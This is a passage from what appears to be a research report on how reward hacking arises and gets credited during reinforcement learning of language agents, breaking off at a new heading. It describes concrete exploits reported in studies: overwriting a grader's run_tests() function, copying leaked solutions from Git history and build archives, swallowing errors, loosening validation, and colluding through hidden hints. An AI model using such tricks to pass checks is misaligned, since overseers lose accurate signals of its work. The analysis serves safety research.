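Some exploits pay off whoever finishes the task, and others need a partner who knows what the setup was for. Farquhar and colleagues have a way to tell them apart. They take the summaries that a trained agent writes, give them to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash for the decision, and compare its reward with what the agent earns when it decides for itself:

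$$\text{learned decision advantage}=\frac{R_{\text{agent}}-R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

If an agent earns 0.8 and the frozen model earns 0.4 from the same summaries, the advantage is 50%. An advantage near zero means that the summaries are enough for the frozen model to earn about as much as the agent.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the advantage started low and rose gradually. The experimenters infer that the agent found two hacks in turn. Early on, it exploited the way an untrained model already reacts to a favourable or unfavourable summary. Later it got better at reading its own hints, and the frozen model got worse at using them. They regard the early strategy as almost a single-step hack because it needs so little coordination.

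A high learned decision advantage can come from a coordinated hack or from skill at the decision, and only the nationality test distinguishes the two. The MONA agent, which did not use nationality, had an advantage of about 50%, and the hacking agent ended at a similar level. The MONA agent wrote neutral summaries and became good at the decision. If it earned about 0.4, the frozen model must have earned about 0.2 from the same summaries, which means the MONA agent was right 70% of the time and the frozen model 60%.

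How much a change of completer helps a value predictor depends on the hack. A frozen model or an old checkpoint would offer some protection against the late hack, because neither can decode the agent's hints well. It would offer little against the early, uncoordinated hack, which the agent found first and which nearly any completer carries out.

### How fast exploit rates move in training

The studies below measured how often models exploit, so they give a sense of how high the rates get and how quickly. They did not measure how much the payoffs raised the predicted value of earlier steps. Several of the runs had no value model because they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and gives each whole attempt one score.

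In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The grader calls a function named `run_tests()`, and a flaw lets the model's answer replace that function by defining its own version. The prompt gives the function's name but does not mention the flaw. A response counts as a hack only if it defines the function, passes its own version and fails the real tests.

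Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of responses. At that rate, about one in four training batches of 256 responses would contain an attempt. In every run, hacks outnumbered correct answers after 80 to 100 training steps. At the end of training (step 200), the model hacked in about 79% of responses to evaluation problems, and in another 14% it overwrote the function and also solved the problem. Models trained on the same problems without the flaw hacked about 0% of the time, so the flaw caused the hacking. The evaluation varied the function names to rule out that the model had only memorized one.

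All of this happens within a single response, so there is no separate setup step. But if overwriting the function counts as the setup, the follow-through rate at the end was about 79 out of 93, or 85%. An overall count of hacks understates how often the model tried the exploit.

The researchers also used a detector that made no mistakes to drop every hacking response from the updates. The trained model still hacked 0.9% of the time, and it overwrote the test function more and more often as training went on. Dropping the hacks removed their payoff from the training signal, but responses that overwrote the function and were also correct kept their reward. Penalizing hacks instead of dropping them brought the hacking rate to about zero.

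EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, studied exploits at the stage when they are still too rare to observe easily. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on coding problems whose graders have known flaws, each with a hint about the flaw. It then measured how often the model exploited kinds of flaw absent from its training data, in up to 64 attempts per problem.

The group also tried to estimate the same rates by importance sampling. This method starts the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, counts how often an exploit follows, and scales the count by how likely the model was to write those words on its own.

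| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

The measured rate grew about two-thousandfold. The estimates from prompting were two to five orders of magnitude too low through checkpoint 15 and later exceeded 100%, so a rare follow-through rate is evidently hard to measure this way. The early estimates seem to have been too low because most early exploits were accidents. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits came from reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", so the planted openings didn't reflect how most exploits arose. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%.

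The same data include rare histories with a high follow-through rate. At checkpoint 1, the model exploited in 0.029% of ordinary attempts. When its reasoning began with five words from a copy of the model that had been tuned to exploit, it went on to exploit 4.1% of the time, and when it began with a hundred words, the rate was 18.6%. The model would almost never have written those openings on its own, since even a five-word opening had a probability on the order of one in ten million.

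EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of exploits, partly because it gives a more predictable learning curve. The speed of the rise is therefore weak evidence of how fast it would happen in reinforcement learning, where a model has to find an exploit by chance before it can learn it.

Reinforcement learning can spread reward hacking beyond the task where a model learned it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after further reinforcement learning on a different task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 3% before both stages of training to 38% after them. An agent that takes a setup step on a new kind of task could therefore go on to exploit it a sizeable fraction of the time, even before that step has ever led to reward there.

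Exploit rates do not always climb. Farquhar and colleagues built a third language-model environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The winner of each auction keeps the difference between its limit and the price it pays. They expected agents trained over the whole series to collude by taking turns winning at low prices. The agents did try this, and their rewards jumped when they did. Some announced their limits openly, and one scheme hid the limit in the size of the opening bid. But the agents always drifted back to bidding up to their limits. The experimenters mostly blame the learning setup, in which two agents were changing at once and episodes were much longer. Collusion also raises an agent's reward only if the other bidder follows through.

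### Hacks in the logs of agent training

Reports from 2026 on larger training runs describe exploits with recognizable setup steps. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), coding agents searched a project's Git history during training for the commit with the reference solution. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour, and also saw agents copy finished code from build directories, package archives and spare copies of the source. One agent copied its target code from a parallel folder and then fixed the resulting import errors.

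In one reported early training run on feature-development tasks, agents recovered existing code in 12.33% of all rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. If every rollout that recovered code earned a positive reward, about 29% of all rollouts earned one.

The follow-through rate for a step is the share of rollouts taking that step that go on to copy the code, and neither figure measures it. The 42.84% is the share of successes that were hacks, which conditions on the outcome, whereas a value predictor conditions on the history so far. The follow-through rate would depend on the step. Nearly every coding agent lists the files in a project, so the rate for that step would be close to 12%. Far fewer agents open an old build directory, and those that do are probably about to copy from it.

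Zhang and colleagues removed the leaked code and protected the test files. Another weakness in the same project's grading suggests how hard it can be to remove a rewarded behaviour. On office tasks, a lenient grader gave full marks to a rollout in which tool calls had failed to parse 90 times over 144 turns. Two training steps later, parsing failures appeared in every office rollout in the batch and in 94.3% of turns. After a restart, a small penalty per error worked for a while, but then the problem returned. It returned again after a second restart with shorter rollouts. Training stayed stable only after Zhang and colleagues began ending each rollout with zero reward at its first malformed call.

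The low rate in *MiMo-V2.6* followed repeated rounds before training in which the developers had agents search the environments for hacks, then repaired what the agents found. The developers also audited rollouts during the run. Each update used about 25,000 rollouts, so a rate just under 2% would still be close to 500 hacks per update. On some of the coding tasks, a grading model reset the reward to zero when it confirmed that a solution relied on a leaked answer. For a predictor fitted to the corrected returns, this lowers the average return of exploiting, $R_E$, but does not change the follow-through rate.

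The figure also depends on what counts as a hack. In a comparison run without the online grader, the agents learned to swallow errors, loosen validation and change settings specifically for the evaluation, all to raise their chance of passing the tests. Farquhar and colleagues' broad definition of reward hacking covers most of this behavior, but a detector that looks for leaked answers would miss most of it.

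## The distance between setup and payoff

In the test-writing task, the payoff comes one turn after the setup. On a longer task, a coding agent might open an old build archive at step 12 and not copy from it until step 90. Whether the credit for opening the archive fades over that gap depends mostly on how the developer constructs the training labels.

### Distance and the Monte Carlo target

A Monte Carlo target is the return of a finished rollout. Computing it requires the whole episode, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, so the label for step 12 isn't available until the task ends. Without a discount, the predicted value of a step is still the average return of the rollouts that pass through it, however many steps remain until the payoff.

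Suppose the agent must run ten routine commands after the setup step before it has any chance to exploit, and that these commands have no effect on the outcome. Predicted values satisfy

$$V(h_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{t+1})\mid h_t\big]$$

In the running example, at a follow-through rate of 30%, the predicted value is 0.615 right after the setup step and stays there through all ten commands. It would also stay there through 200 commands, because distance matters only if the steps in between affect the outcome.

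### Chances to leave the exploit path

Often they do. At each later step the agent might turn to honest work instead. If it stays on the exploit path with probability $p$ at each of $n$ steps, and never comes back once it has left, the follow-through rate is

$$q=p^{\,n}$$

With ten such steps, $q$ is 35% if $p$ is 0.9, 11% if $p$ is 0.8 and 3% if $p$ is 0.7. The break-even rate in the running example is 9%, so training favours the setup step at 0.9, barely favours it at 0.8 and discourages it at 0.7. The largest distance at which training still favours the setup step is six steps for $p=0.7$, 22 for $p=0.9$ and 238 for $p=0.99$.

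Compounding also magnifies increases in $p$, so raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 nearly quadruples the follow-through rate over ten steps. The distance to the payoff also shrinks as the agent advances. With $p=0.7$, the setup step scores 0.466, below the ordinary step's 0.50, but after four steps along the path, the predicted value is 0.515. Training can therefore discourage an agent from starting a hack while still encouraging it to continue one.

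The formula assumes that an agent that leaves the path can't return to it, but many setups stay in place. Trivial tests stay in the test file and a leaked solution stays on the disk, so the agent can exploit them at any later step. If it does so with probability $c$ at each step, the follow-through rate after $n$ steps is $1-(1-c)^n$, which rises with distance. A 1% chance per step gives 9.6% over ten steps, just above the break-even rate, and 39% over fifty, so a lasting setup can earn more credit in a longer task.

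### Noise in the label

A long stretch of varied steps can also make the label noisier, by an amount that depends on the reward. If a rollout earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, a single label has variance $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the average return after the step. This variance is at most 0.25, however far the step is from the end.

If the return adds up many smaller rewards, its variance does grow. Suppose every later step also earns a small reward for tidy tool use, unrelated to the setup and with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 steps, these rewards add 1.0 to the variance, four times the most that success or failure can contribute. The average difference between the setup step's 0.615 and the ordinary step's 0.50 stays the same, but detecting it would take about 750 rollouts through each step instead of about 150.

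Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a task around this problem. The agent chooses between two branches of a tree, one of which has a higher expected reward, and then moves at random to a leaf. Each node it passes adds a fixed amount to a total that the agent receives only at the end. Learning from Monte Carlo estimates was slow because most of that total does not depend on the first choice. Their method, which redistributes the return over the steps, was faster at every delay they tested.

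### Discounting

A discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$. If the exploit and honest work both pay at the end of the task, the discount shrinks them equally, and the net advantage becomes

$$\gamma^k\big[q\,(R_E-R_H)-(V_0-R_H)\big]$$

Discounting a more distant payoff shrinks the setup step's advantage but doesn't change its sign or the break-even rate. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a payoff 50 steps away, the advantage of 0.115 at a 30% follow-through rate falls to 0.070. The noise in the label shrinks by the same factor, so the advantage is no harder to detect.

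The advantage does shrink relative to immediate rewards as the payoff gets farther away. A bonus reward of 0.02 from an overseer for the ordinary step outweighs the setup step's discounted advantage once the payoff is at least 35 steps away with $\gamma=0.95$, or at least 175 with $\gamma=0.99$.

Copying a finished solution is usually quicker than writing one, and a discount favors quicker routes to reward. If honest work takes 50 more steps from either starting point and the exploit takes 20, setting $\gamma=0.99$ lowers the break-even rate from 9% to 5.5%. If the exploit instead takes 100 steps, the rate rises from 9% to 32%. A developer who adds a discount to weaken distant hacks therefore makes shortcuts more attractive.

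### Bootstrapped targets

A developer need not wait for the end of the rollout. A bootstrapped target uses the predictor's own estimate at the next step, together with any reward $r$ received on the way there. Two versions give very different results for a setup step:

$$y_{\text{average}}=r+\gamma\,V(h')\qquad\qquad y_{\text{best}}=r+\gamma\max_a Q(h',a)$$

Here $h'$ is the history one step later. $V(h')$ is its predicted value under the completion policy, and $Q(h',a)$ is the predicted return if the agent takes action $a$ next.

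The average version converges to the same value as the Monte Carlo target. On the ten-step path with $p=0.8$, the exploit is worth 1 at the payoff. One step earlier, the agent stays on the path 80% of the time and otherwise gets the honest 0.45, so the value is $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.45=0.89$. A step before that, it is 0.802. Ten steps before the payoff, it is about 0.509, which matches the Monte Carlo value of $0.45+0.55\times0.8^{10}$.

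With the best-next-action version, continuing towards the exploit is worth more at every step than the honest alternative's 0.45. The honest alternative therefore does not affect the calculation, and the value is still 1 ten steps back.

| Chance of staying on the path at each step | Follow-through rate over ten steps | Value of setup step, Monte Carlo or average next value | Value of setup step, best next action |
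|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.642 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.509 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.466 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.451 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.450 | 0.450 |

These figures assume that the data contain every transition along the path and that the predictor has converged. Under those conditions, the follow-through rate has no effect, and the setup step has a higher predicted value than the ordinary step whenever the exploit gives a reward above 0.50. If the exploit works only 80% of the time, the last column shows 0.8, because the predictor takes the maximum over the agent's actions but still averages over chance outcomes.

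Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a standard illustration of this difference, in which an agent has to cross a grid from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, and falling gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. During training, the agent makes a random move 10% of the time. SARSA, whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer route away from the edge because its values include the occasional fall. Q-learning, whose target uses the best next action, learns the short route along the edge and keeps falling off during training. Taking the maximum leaves these falls out of Q-learning's values, just as it leaves the agent's honest completions out of the value of a setup step.

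Language agents can write any text at each step, so the exact maximum over their actions can't be computed. Sampling a few candidates and passing back the value of the best one approximates it. If each sampled step has a 50% chance of staying on the exploit path, at least one of five samples will stay on it 97% of the time. Over ten steps, the effective follow-through rate is then 73%, compared with 0.1% for single samples, and the setup step is worth 0.85.

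One-step bootstrapping has its own delay, because credit moves back only one step per update. An exploit ten steps away needs many updates before it affects the setup step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the number of updates needed to correct the resulting bias grows exponentially with the delay. Until enough updates have been made, the prediction stays close to its starting value. Fitting the predictor to a stored batch of rollouts until it converges removes this delay.

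### Combining evidence from different rollouts

Bootstrapping can also give a setup step credit from rollouts that never contained it. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, illustrate this with an online shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those buy. A Monte Carlo estimate for one version uses only the sales to visitors who saw that version. Their temporal-difference estimate, which bootstraps from the average next value, multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout. It measures that purchase rate across visitors from all 100 versions.

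The same thing happens if several routes lead to one exploitable situation. Suppose 100 rollouts reach an open build archive, 5 by route A and 95 by route B. None of the 5 goes on to exploit it, and 20 of the 95 do. The Monte Carlo value of route A is then about 0.45, since all 5 of its rollouts finished honestly. Bootstrapping first estimates the value of having the archive open from all 100 rollouts, 20% of which exploit it, and so gives route A a value of 0.56. Route A's advantage over an ordinary step worth 0.50 therefore changes from negative to positive.

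The bootstrapped figure may well be the better one. If the follow-through rate really is 20% on both routes, five rollouts will contain no exploit about a third of the time. Cheikhi and Russo prove that, with many rollouts, the ratio of bootstrapping's squared error to the other method's equals a coefficient that measures what share of the rollouts through the later states came through the step in question. For route A, where all of the uncertainty comes after the archive is open, that coefficient is about 0.05. But if agents on route A opened the archive for an honest reason that also makes them less likely to copy from it, pooling gives them credit for other agents' hacks. Cheikhi and Russo point out the same risk for the shop, where the estimate is biased if the purchase rate depends on which page the visitor saw.

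The best-next-action target joins separate rollouts even more strongly. In the limit, a single exploit after route B gives route A the full value of 1.0, even though no rollout contains both route A and an exploit.

How much pooling occurs depends on how the predictor represents the past. Cheikhi and Russo note that the benefit disappears if the state records how the visitor reached the checkout, because no two versions then share a state. A language agent's history is its full transcript, which only grows, so if the state is the full transcript, two routes that diverge never reach the same state again. Grünewälder and Obermayer (2009), in *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator*, prove that the undiscounted Monte Carlo estimate is the best unbiased one if every rollout relevant to a step's value passes through that step, as is the case with full transcripts. But a neural network treats similar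 transcripts alike, so some pooling returns, and how much depends on which transcripts the network can distinguish.

In a simulated chain of 120 layers with five states each, bootstrapping cut the squared error of a single state's value about fivefold and the error of the difference between two states by up to a hundredfold. It helps more with the difference because everything after the two states' rollouts first cross cancels out. Rollouts from two harmless edits that lead to the same program cross quickly. A setup step leaves the task in a different condition, so its rollouts may not cross those of an ordinary step until the end. If so, bootstrapping helps least with the comparison that determines whether training encourages the setup.

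### Methods that shorten the delay

Much of the work on long tasks tries to credit actions for results that come much later. The simplest method is to divide the return equally among all the steps of the rollout, which *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists as an earlier approach. If all rollouts have $T$ steps, a setup step then receives $V(h)/T$ on average. This share is small, but comparing it with the ordinary step's share gives the same result as before, however far away the payoff is.

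Arjona-Medina and colleagues reward each step by the change in predicted return, using a recurrent neural network to make the predictions. One of their test tasks resembles a reward hack whose setup lowers reward at first. The agent makes 20 moves. If its first two are up and then right, it loses 50 immediately and gains 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. Moves after the second have no effect. As the delay grew, the method learned this task exponentially faster than the bootstrapping and reward-shaping methods they compared it with. If the 150 were the payoff of an exploit, the method would presumably learn the exploit just as quickly.

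The way the method collects data could also raise the credit. It keeps rollouts with unexpected delayed rewards in a special buffer and samples those with large prediction errors more often. This makes sense when good results are rare, but a first successful exploit is also an unexpected delayed reward. If 3 out of 100 rollouts with the setup step end in an exploit, and the buffer replays those 3 ten times as often as the others, the follow-through rate in the training data is about 24%, well above break-even.

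A network that predicts the return from the whole rollout may give the setup step and other early actions no credit, because the later states can account for the result completely. For example, if the agent visibly copies the answer at step 90, the network can predict the return from that step alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away, and they design their network to avoid it so that early causes receive credit. A value predictor that uses only the history up to the setup step does not have this problem, since the copying has not happened yet.

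### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues varied the distance between setup and payoff in Camera Dropbox, the gridworld in which an agent can block a camera and then push two boxes into a hole. They adapted it from a toy model that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015.

The standard board is a four-by-four grid with the hole in the bottom left corner. The camera stands to the right of the bottom row and looks along it towards the hole. The agent and two boxes start in random positions, with no box on the edge and every box within reach of the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. The observed reward is 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 for every step. The ideal reward, which the agent never receives, is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further one. Since the step penalties total at most 0.5, pushing in a second box always increases the total observed reward, even after the penalties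 for the extra steps.

The approval was again the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, here the best policy under the ideal reward. To simulate a worse overseer, the experimenters added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$.

#### The optimization horizon

The main experiments use value iteration, a method that computes exact values for every position on the board. It starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeats the update

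$$V_t(s)\leftarrow\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

where the reward $r$ includes the approval. After $M$ updates the agent takes the action with the highest value. $M$ is the optimization horizon, the number of steps ahead whose rewards count. With $M=1$ this is MONA, and with $M=50$ it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Because the update takes a maximum, it counts the full payoff of any hack that fits inside the horizon, as the best-next-action target does. The fully myopic agent did not hack, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. Starting positions vary, so some hacks come within reach at shorter horizons than others.

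When approval was accurate, the agent did the task as intended even with a horizon of one step. As approval became noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, which brought it closer to the horizons at which it hacked. Even with large noise, there were some horizons at which the agent performed well without hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues also removed the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval ($\varepsilon=0.9$).

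A version with a neural network and a standard policy-gradient algorithm, PPO, gave the same contrast over ten trials. Heath calculates from the experimenters' released data that the ordinary agent ended up hacking in 91.5% of episodes and doing the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked. Heath tried a four-step horizon in his learned-approval runs, and those agents also mostly failed at the task rather than hacking.

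#### Harder hacks

Two further experiments changed the distance. A larger board lengthened the route to the hack, but also the intended route, and the results stayed qualitatively the same.

In a modified board with four semi-translucent boxes, the number needed to block the camera is set to one, two or three. Requiring more boxes lengthens the hack but not the intended delivery. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent began to hack. The protection against hacking therefore comes from how much longer the hack is than honest work. Farquhar and colleagues add that a developer won't know how complicated an undiscovered hack is and will have to guess conservatively.

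A short horizon also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid the hack. In one small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns the best possible return, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Similarly, a short-horizon agent might take a setup step because it happens to look good in the short term, and then be close enough to the payoff to exploit it. They consider this much less dangerous than deliberately optimizing for the hack, and unlikely for long hacks in the real world.

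#### What a fitted predictor would change

None of these experiments used a predictor fitted to realized returns. The approval came from a policy that delivers one box and so never follows through on the hack, which meant that blocking the camera earned no credit for hacking at any distance. The experiments show that distance can keep an agent from finding a hack through optimization, but they don't test whether a predictor would assign the setup a higher value because of the later payoff.

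We can make a rough estimate from the rules. Suppose the intended delivery takes 10 moves and returns 0.90. Blocking the camera and then delivering one box takes 15 moves and returns 0.85, and the full hack takes 25 and returns 1.75. Blocking the camera then breaks even with the intended delivery if the agent follows through with the full hack $0.05/0.90$, or 5.6%, of the time. If the developer fitted the predictor to rollouts from the ordinary agent, the follow-through rate would be at least 91.5%, because the agent can't hack without blocking the camera. The predicted value of a blocked camera would be at least 1.67.

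An agent that optimizes only one step would see values of 1.67 for blocking the camera and 0.90 for leaving it alone. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath ran this version. If the estimate is right, requiring two or three boxes would help only if it made the completion policy less likely to finish the hack.

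## What the predictor can tell apart

The estimate of 1.67 for blocking the camera assumes that the predictor can recognize a blocked camera, which should be easy on a four-by-four board. In a coding agent's transcript, a setup step may be one command among hundreds and look much like commands that don't set up a hack. The credit the step gets then depends on which histories the predictor treats alike.

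### Setup steps among lookalikes

A neural network turns a history into a set of features, and two histories with the same features get the same prediction. Write $\phi(h)$ for the features of history $h$. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average return over all rollouts that share them:

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}[\,G\mid\phi(h)\,]$$

Suppose some rollouts open an old build archive that contains a finished solution, while others open a current build folder to check an error message. If the predictor can't distinguish these steps, it gives them the same value. Let $w$ be the share of setup steps (opening the archive) in this group and $\Delta$ the net advantage the setup step would have on its own. If the harmless steps are worth as much as the ordinary step, every step in the group gets a net advantage of $w\Delta$.

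In the running example, $\Delta$ is 0.115 at a follow-through rate of 30%. If setups are 10% of the group, each step in the group gets an advantage of about 0.012. Compared with separate estimates for setups and lookalikes, each setup gets 0.103 less credit and each lookalike gets 0.012 more. The total credit stays the same but is spread over ten steps instead of one.

This slows the learning of the setup step. Under the idealized update described earlier, 20 updates at 0.115 raise a step from 5% of choices to about 34%, while 20 updates at 0.012 raise it to only about 6%. If the ordinary step also belongs to the group, the predictor gives both options the same score.

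Blurring reduces the setup step's credit only slightly when setups are common. If setups make up 90% of the group, the setup step gets 0.104, almost its full credit, and every harmless step that resembles it gets the same credit.

Blurring can also reverse the sign of the advantage when the lookalikes are slightly better or worse than the ordinary step. At a follow-through rate of 2%, the setup step is worth 0.461, so training should discourage it. But if its lookalikes are worth 0.52, the group's value is 0.514, and training encourages the setup step too. If the lookalikes are worth 0.48, a setup step worth 0.615 is assigned 0.494, and training discourages it.

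Fitting pushes the network to separate setups from lookalikes because doing so lowers the loss. The squared error falls by $w(1-w)\Delta^2$, or 0.0012 in the example with 10% setups. That is about half a percent of the variance of a success-or-failure return, which is about 0.25, so a network trained on few rollouts may never learn the distinction. If the exploit raised the step's value by 0.5, separating its setups would reduce the error by about 9% of that variance. Predictors should therefore learn to recognize the setups of frequent, profitable exploits first.

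The predictor may also identify the archive a little later. Suppose the agent's next command lists the solution file, which distinguishes the archive from an ordinary folder. The prediction then rises from 0.512 to 0.615. If the developer rewards changes in predicted value, the listing command gets 0.103 and the setup step only 0.012. Training then encourages the agent to continue a hack much more than to start one.

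### Memorized returns and shared features

A large network fitted to few rollouts can memorize each one's exact return, because almost every transcript is unique and the network can learn features that identify it. Training on a hundred steps from one rollout doesn't help much, because they all have the same outcome as their label.

If the developer then uses the predictor to score the same rollouts, its predictions equal their realized returns. The setup step gets 1 in a rollout that exploited successfully and 0 in one that failed, as it would under ordinary reinforcement learning. This is in effect the last and least safe of the six ways to construct approval. If the developer instead rewards the change in value, the first unusual step gets all the credit and a later setup step gets none, because the prediction jumps to the final return as soon as the transcript becomes unique.

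Scoring each batch before fitting the predictor to it avoids this. *T1* (2026), a study of agents trained on long command-line tasks, uses values computed before the latest update to its critic (a value predictor trained alongside the agent).

On new rollouts, what matters is whether the memorized ones have something in common. A simple linear model can illustrate this. Let every rollout with the setup step have one shared feature, with weight $u$, and one private feature, with weight $b_k$ for rollout $k$. Let $y_k$ be the rollout's return minus 0.50, the value of the ordinary step. The model can fit every return exactly in many ways. Gradient descent from zero picks the one with the smallest weights:

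$$\min\; u^2+\sum_{k=1}^{n} b_k^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad u+b_k=y_k$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar y$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the $y_k$. A new rollout that takes the setup step has the shared feature but none of the private ones, so its predicted value is $0.50+u$.

With a single training rollout, the prediction is 0.75 if that rollout succeeded and 0.25 if it failed. With 20 rollouts at a follow-through rate of 30%, the predicted advantage averages 0.110, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. With 500 rollouts, it averages 0.115, with a standard deviation of 0.02. So a model can memorize every return in its training data and still assign new setup steps a stable credit for hacking that is close to the correct value.

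However, the shared feature has to be prominent. If its strength is $a$ instead of 1, the model passes on a fraction $na^2/(1+na^2)$ of the average. At a strength of 0.1, 20 rollouts give the setup step an advantage of only 0.019, and 500 give it 0.096. A file path that appears in every exploiting transcript is probably a stronger feature than the tone of a loan summary, which is probably weak, at least at first. If harmless steps have the same feature, $u$ becomes the average over the whole group, and the advantage is diluted again.

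Real networks are not linear, but research on critics points to similar problems. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) found that several small critics that start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data behave almost identically, so averaging them corrects little. Its method instead trains each critic on a separate set of prompts. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the method uses disagreement between the critics to mask out uninformative credit. An exploit that worked on only one critic's prompts would probably make the critics disagree, and masking could remove its credit. If an exploit worked on every set of prompts, the critics would agree and its credit would remain.

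### Task difficulty

Agents tend to hack more on harder tasks, as Roth and colleagues found in their text games. So difficulty affects both how often the agent takes the setup step and how well the rollout ends. A predictor that can't detect difficulty attributes some of difficulty's effect to the setup step.

The following numbers are invented. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Exploits always succeed, and the setup step lowers the success rate of honest work by five percentage points on both kinds of task.

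| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with the setup step | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Follow-through rate | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Value of ordinary step | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Value of setup step | 0.763 | 0.335 | 0.421 |
| Net advantage | −0.038 | +0.235 | −0.100 |

A predictor that takes task difficulty as an input discourages the setup step on easy tasks and strongly encourages it on hard ones. Without that input, the predictor converges to the values in the last column and discourages the step everywhere. Its estimate for the step is low because agents take the step mostly on tasks where nearly everything fails. If agents on hard tasks followed through 60% of the time instead of 30%, the step would have a net advantage of 0.52 on those tasks, but a predictor without the difficulty input would put it at 0.13.

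The error goes the other way if agents take the setup step mostly on easy tasks. The step then gets credit for those tasks' high success rate, even if no agent hacks the reward.

So a predictor that can't judge difficulty might suppress a hack by luck. The developer can't count on this, because the error depends on which tasks the agent takes the step in. The same predictor would also undervalue honest steps that agents use mainly on hard tasks, such as writing a careful debugging script.

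A language agent's history contains the task description, so the predictor can in principle infer the task's difficulty. Some developers also give the predictor information hidden from the agent. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained critics that see the reference answer and a solution for maths problems, and the grading tests and target state for command-line tasks. They note that this introduces no bias if the critic serves only as a baseline and the extra information is independent of the agent's current action, given what the agent can see.

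A critic that reads the grading tests should judge task difficulty better, but it might also learn which tests are easy to pass without solving the task. If its predictions serve as foresight rewards, steps that set up a reward hack would get more credit on exactly the tasks with weak tests. Wei and colleagues did not study reward hacking.

A related weakness is that a score may mean different things on different tasks. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan et al., 2025) tests this by pooling the answers to many maths questions, ranking them by score and checking whether the correct answers rank highest. Its model did better than the existing methods it was compared with. The model learns the probability that each step is the first to go wrong, and its training needs a label for that step, which a developer with only outcomes doesn't have.

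### How well value networks rank steps

The clearest check of a fitted predictor against the true values is in *VinePPO*. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) examined PPO's value network while the algorithm trained language models on maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and averaged the rewards, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03.

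A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of this value. For DeepSeekMath 7B on competition-level problems, the value network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%. It often rated hopeless partial solutions as good, and vice versa. The paper's own method uses no value network. It samples a few new continuations from the partial solution (nine by default) and averages their returns. These estimates were correct 70–90% of the time.

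Ranking matters more for a setup step, because training compares it with an alternative. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value network scored the best one highest. For most of training, the network did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

This happened even though the network looked well trained on the standard measure, explained variance:

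$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that outputs a constant. The value networks scored between 0.7 and 0.9, probably because much of the variance in returns comes from differences between problems, which a network can capture without being able to compare two next steps on the same problem. In the running example, a predictor that ignored the setup step would lose only about 0.005, so a developer can't tell from this measure whether setup steps are getting credit.

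The value network's errors grew as the solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that memorization works for early steps because they resemble the training data, while the network fails to generalize to later steps, which vary more. If so, setup steps late in a long task should get less reliable credit than early ones.

Sampling new continuations from the exact state removes differences in task difficulty, because every continuation attempts the same task. It also evaluates the setup step separately from steps that look similar. Kazemnejad and colleagues obtained higher test accuracy with this method than with PPO. But if the reward had a flaw, the sampled continuations would include exploits as often as the agent currently follows through on the setup, and the setup step would get full credit for them. Each estimate would also be noisy. With nine continuations, an estimate of 0.615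 has a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is larger than the 0.115 advantage.

These models had 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, and most of their reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success. A setup step for a reliable exploit could change that chance much more and so be easier to rank.

#### Larger critics and longer tasks

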